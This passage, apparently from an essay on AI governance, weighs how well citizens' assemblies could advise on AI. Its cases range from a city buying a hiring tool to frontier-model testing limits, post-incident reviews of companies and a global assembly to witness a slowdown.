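The case for a citizens' assembly is strongest when it advises a public body on that body's use of AI, as with the 50 residents considering whether their city should buy the hiring tool. Their task takes little technical knowledge, the council could carry out their advice, and voters could remove the councillors.

A reasonable next step would be for a citizens' assembly to advise a legislature on limits for testing or releasing frontier models. Ireland and East Belgium already have the procedures, but nobody has shown that assembly members can handle this subject well. A legislature could find out fairly cheaply by running a trial with a knowledge test and a comparison group, and promising to answer every recommendation.

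There is less evidence about how well an assembly would review a company's conduct after an incident. Juries give some reason for optimism, but they work with a judge, strict rules of evidence and a right of appeal. Without those safeguards, an assembly's verdict should only be advisory.

Frazier's Constitution Council would have more time to learn than any of the groups described here, but also much more power over companies. Lafont's objection applies to it almost fully, unless Congress had to approve the choice. The evidence is weakest for the global assembly that Landemore and Tang want to witness a slowdown. No assembly has ever had to convince rival governments that neither is cheating, and assemblies' good record on local questions is little reason to expect that one could.
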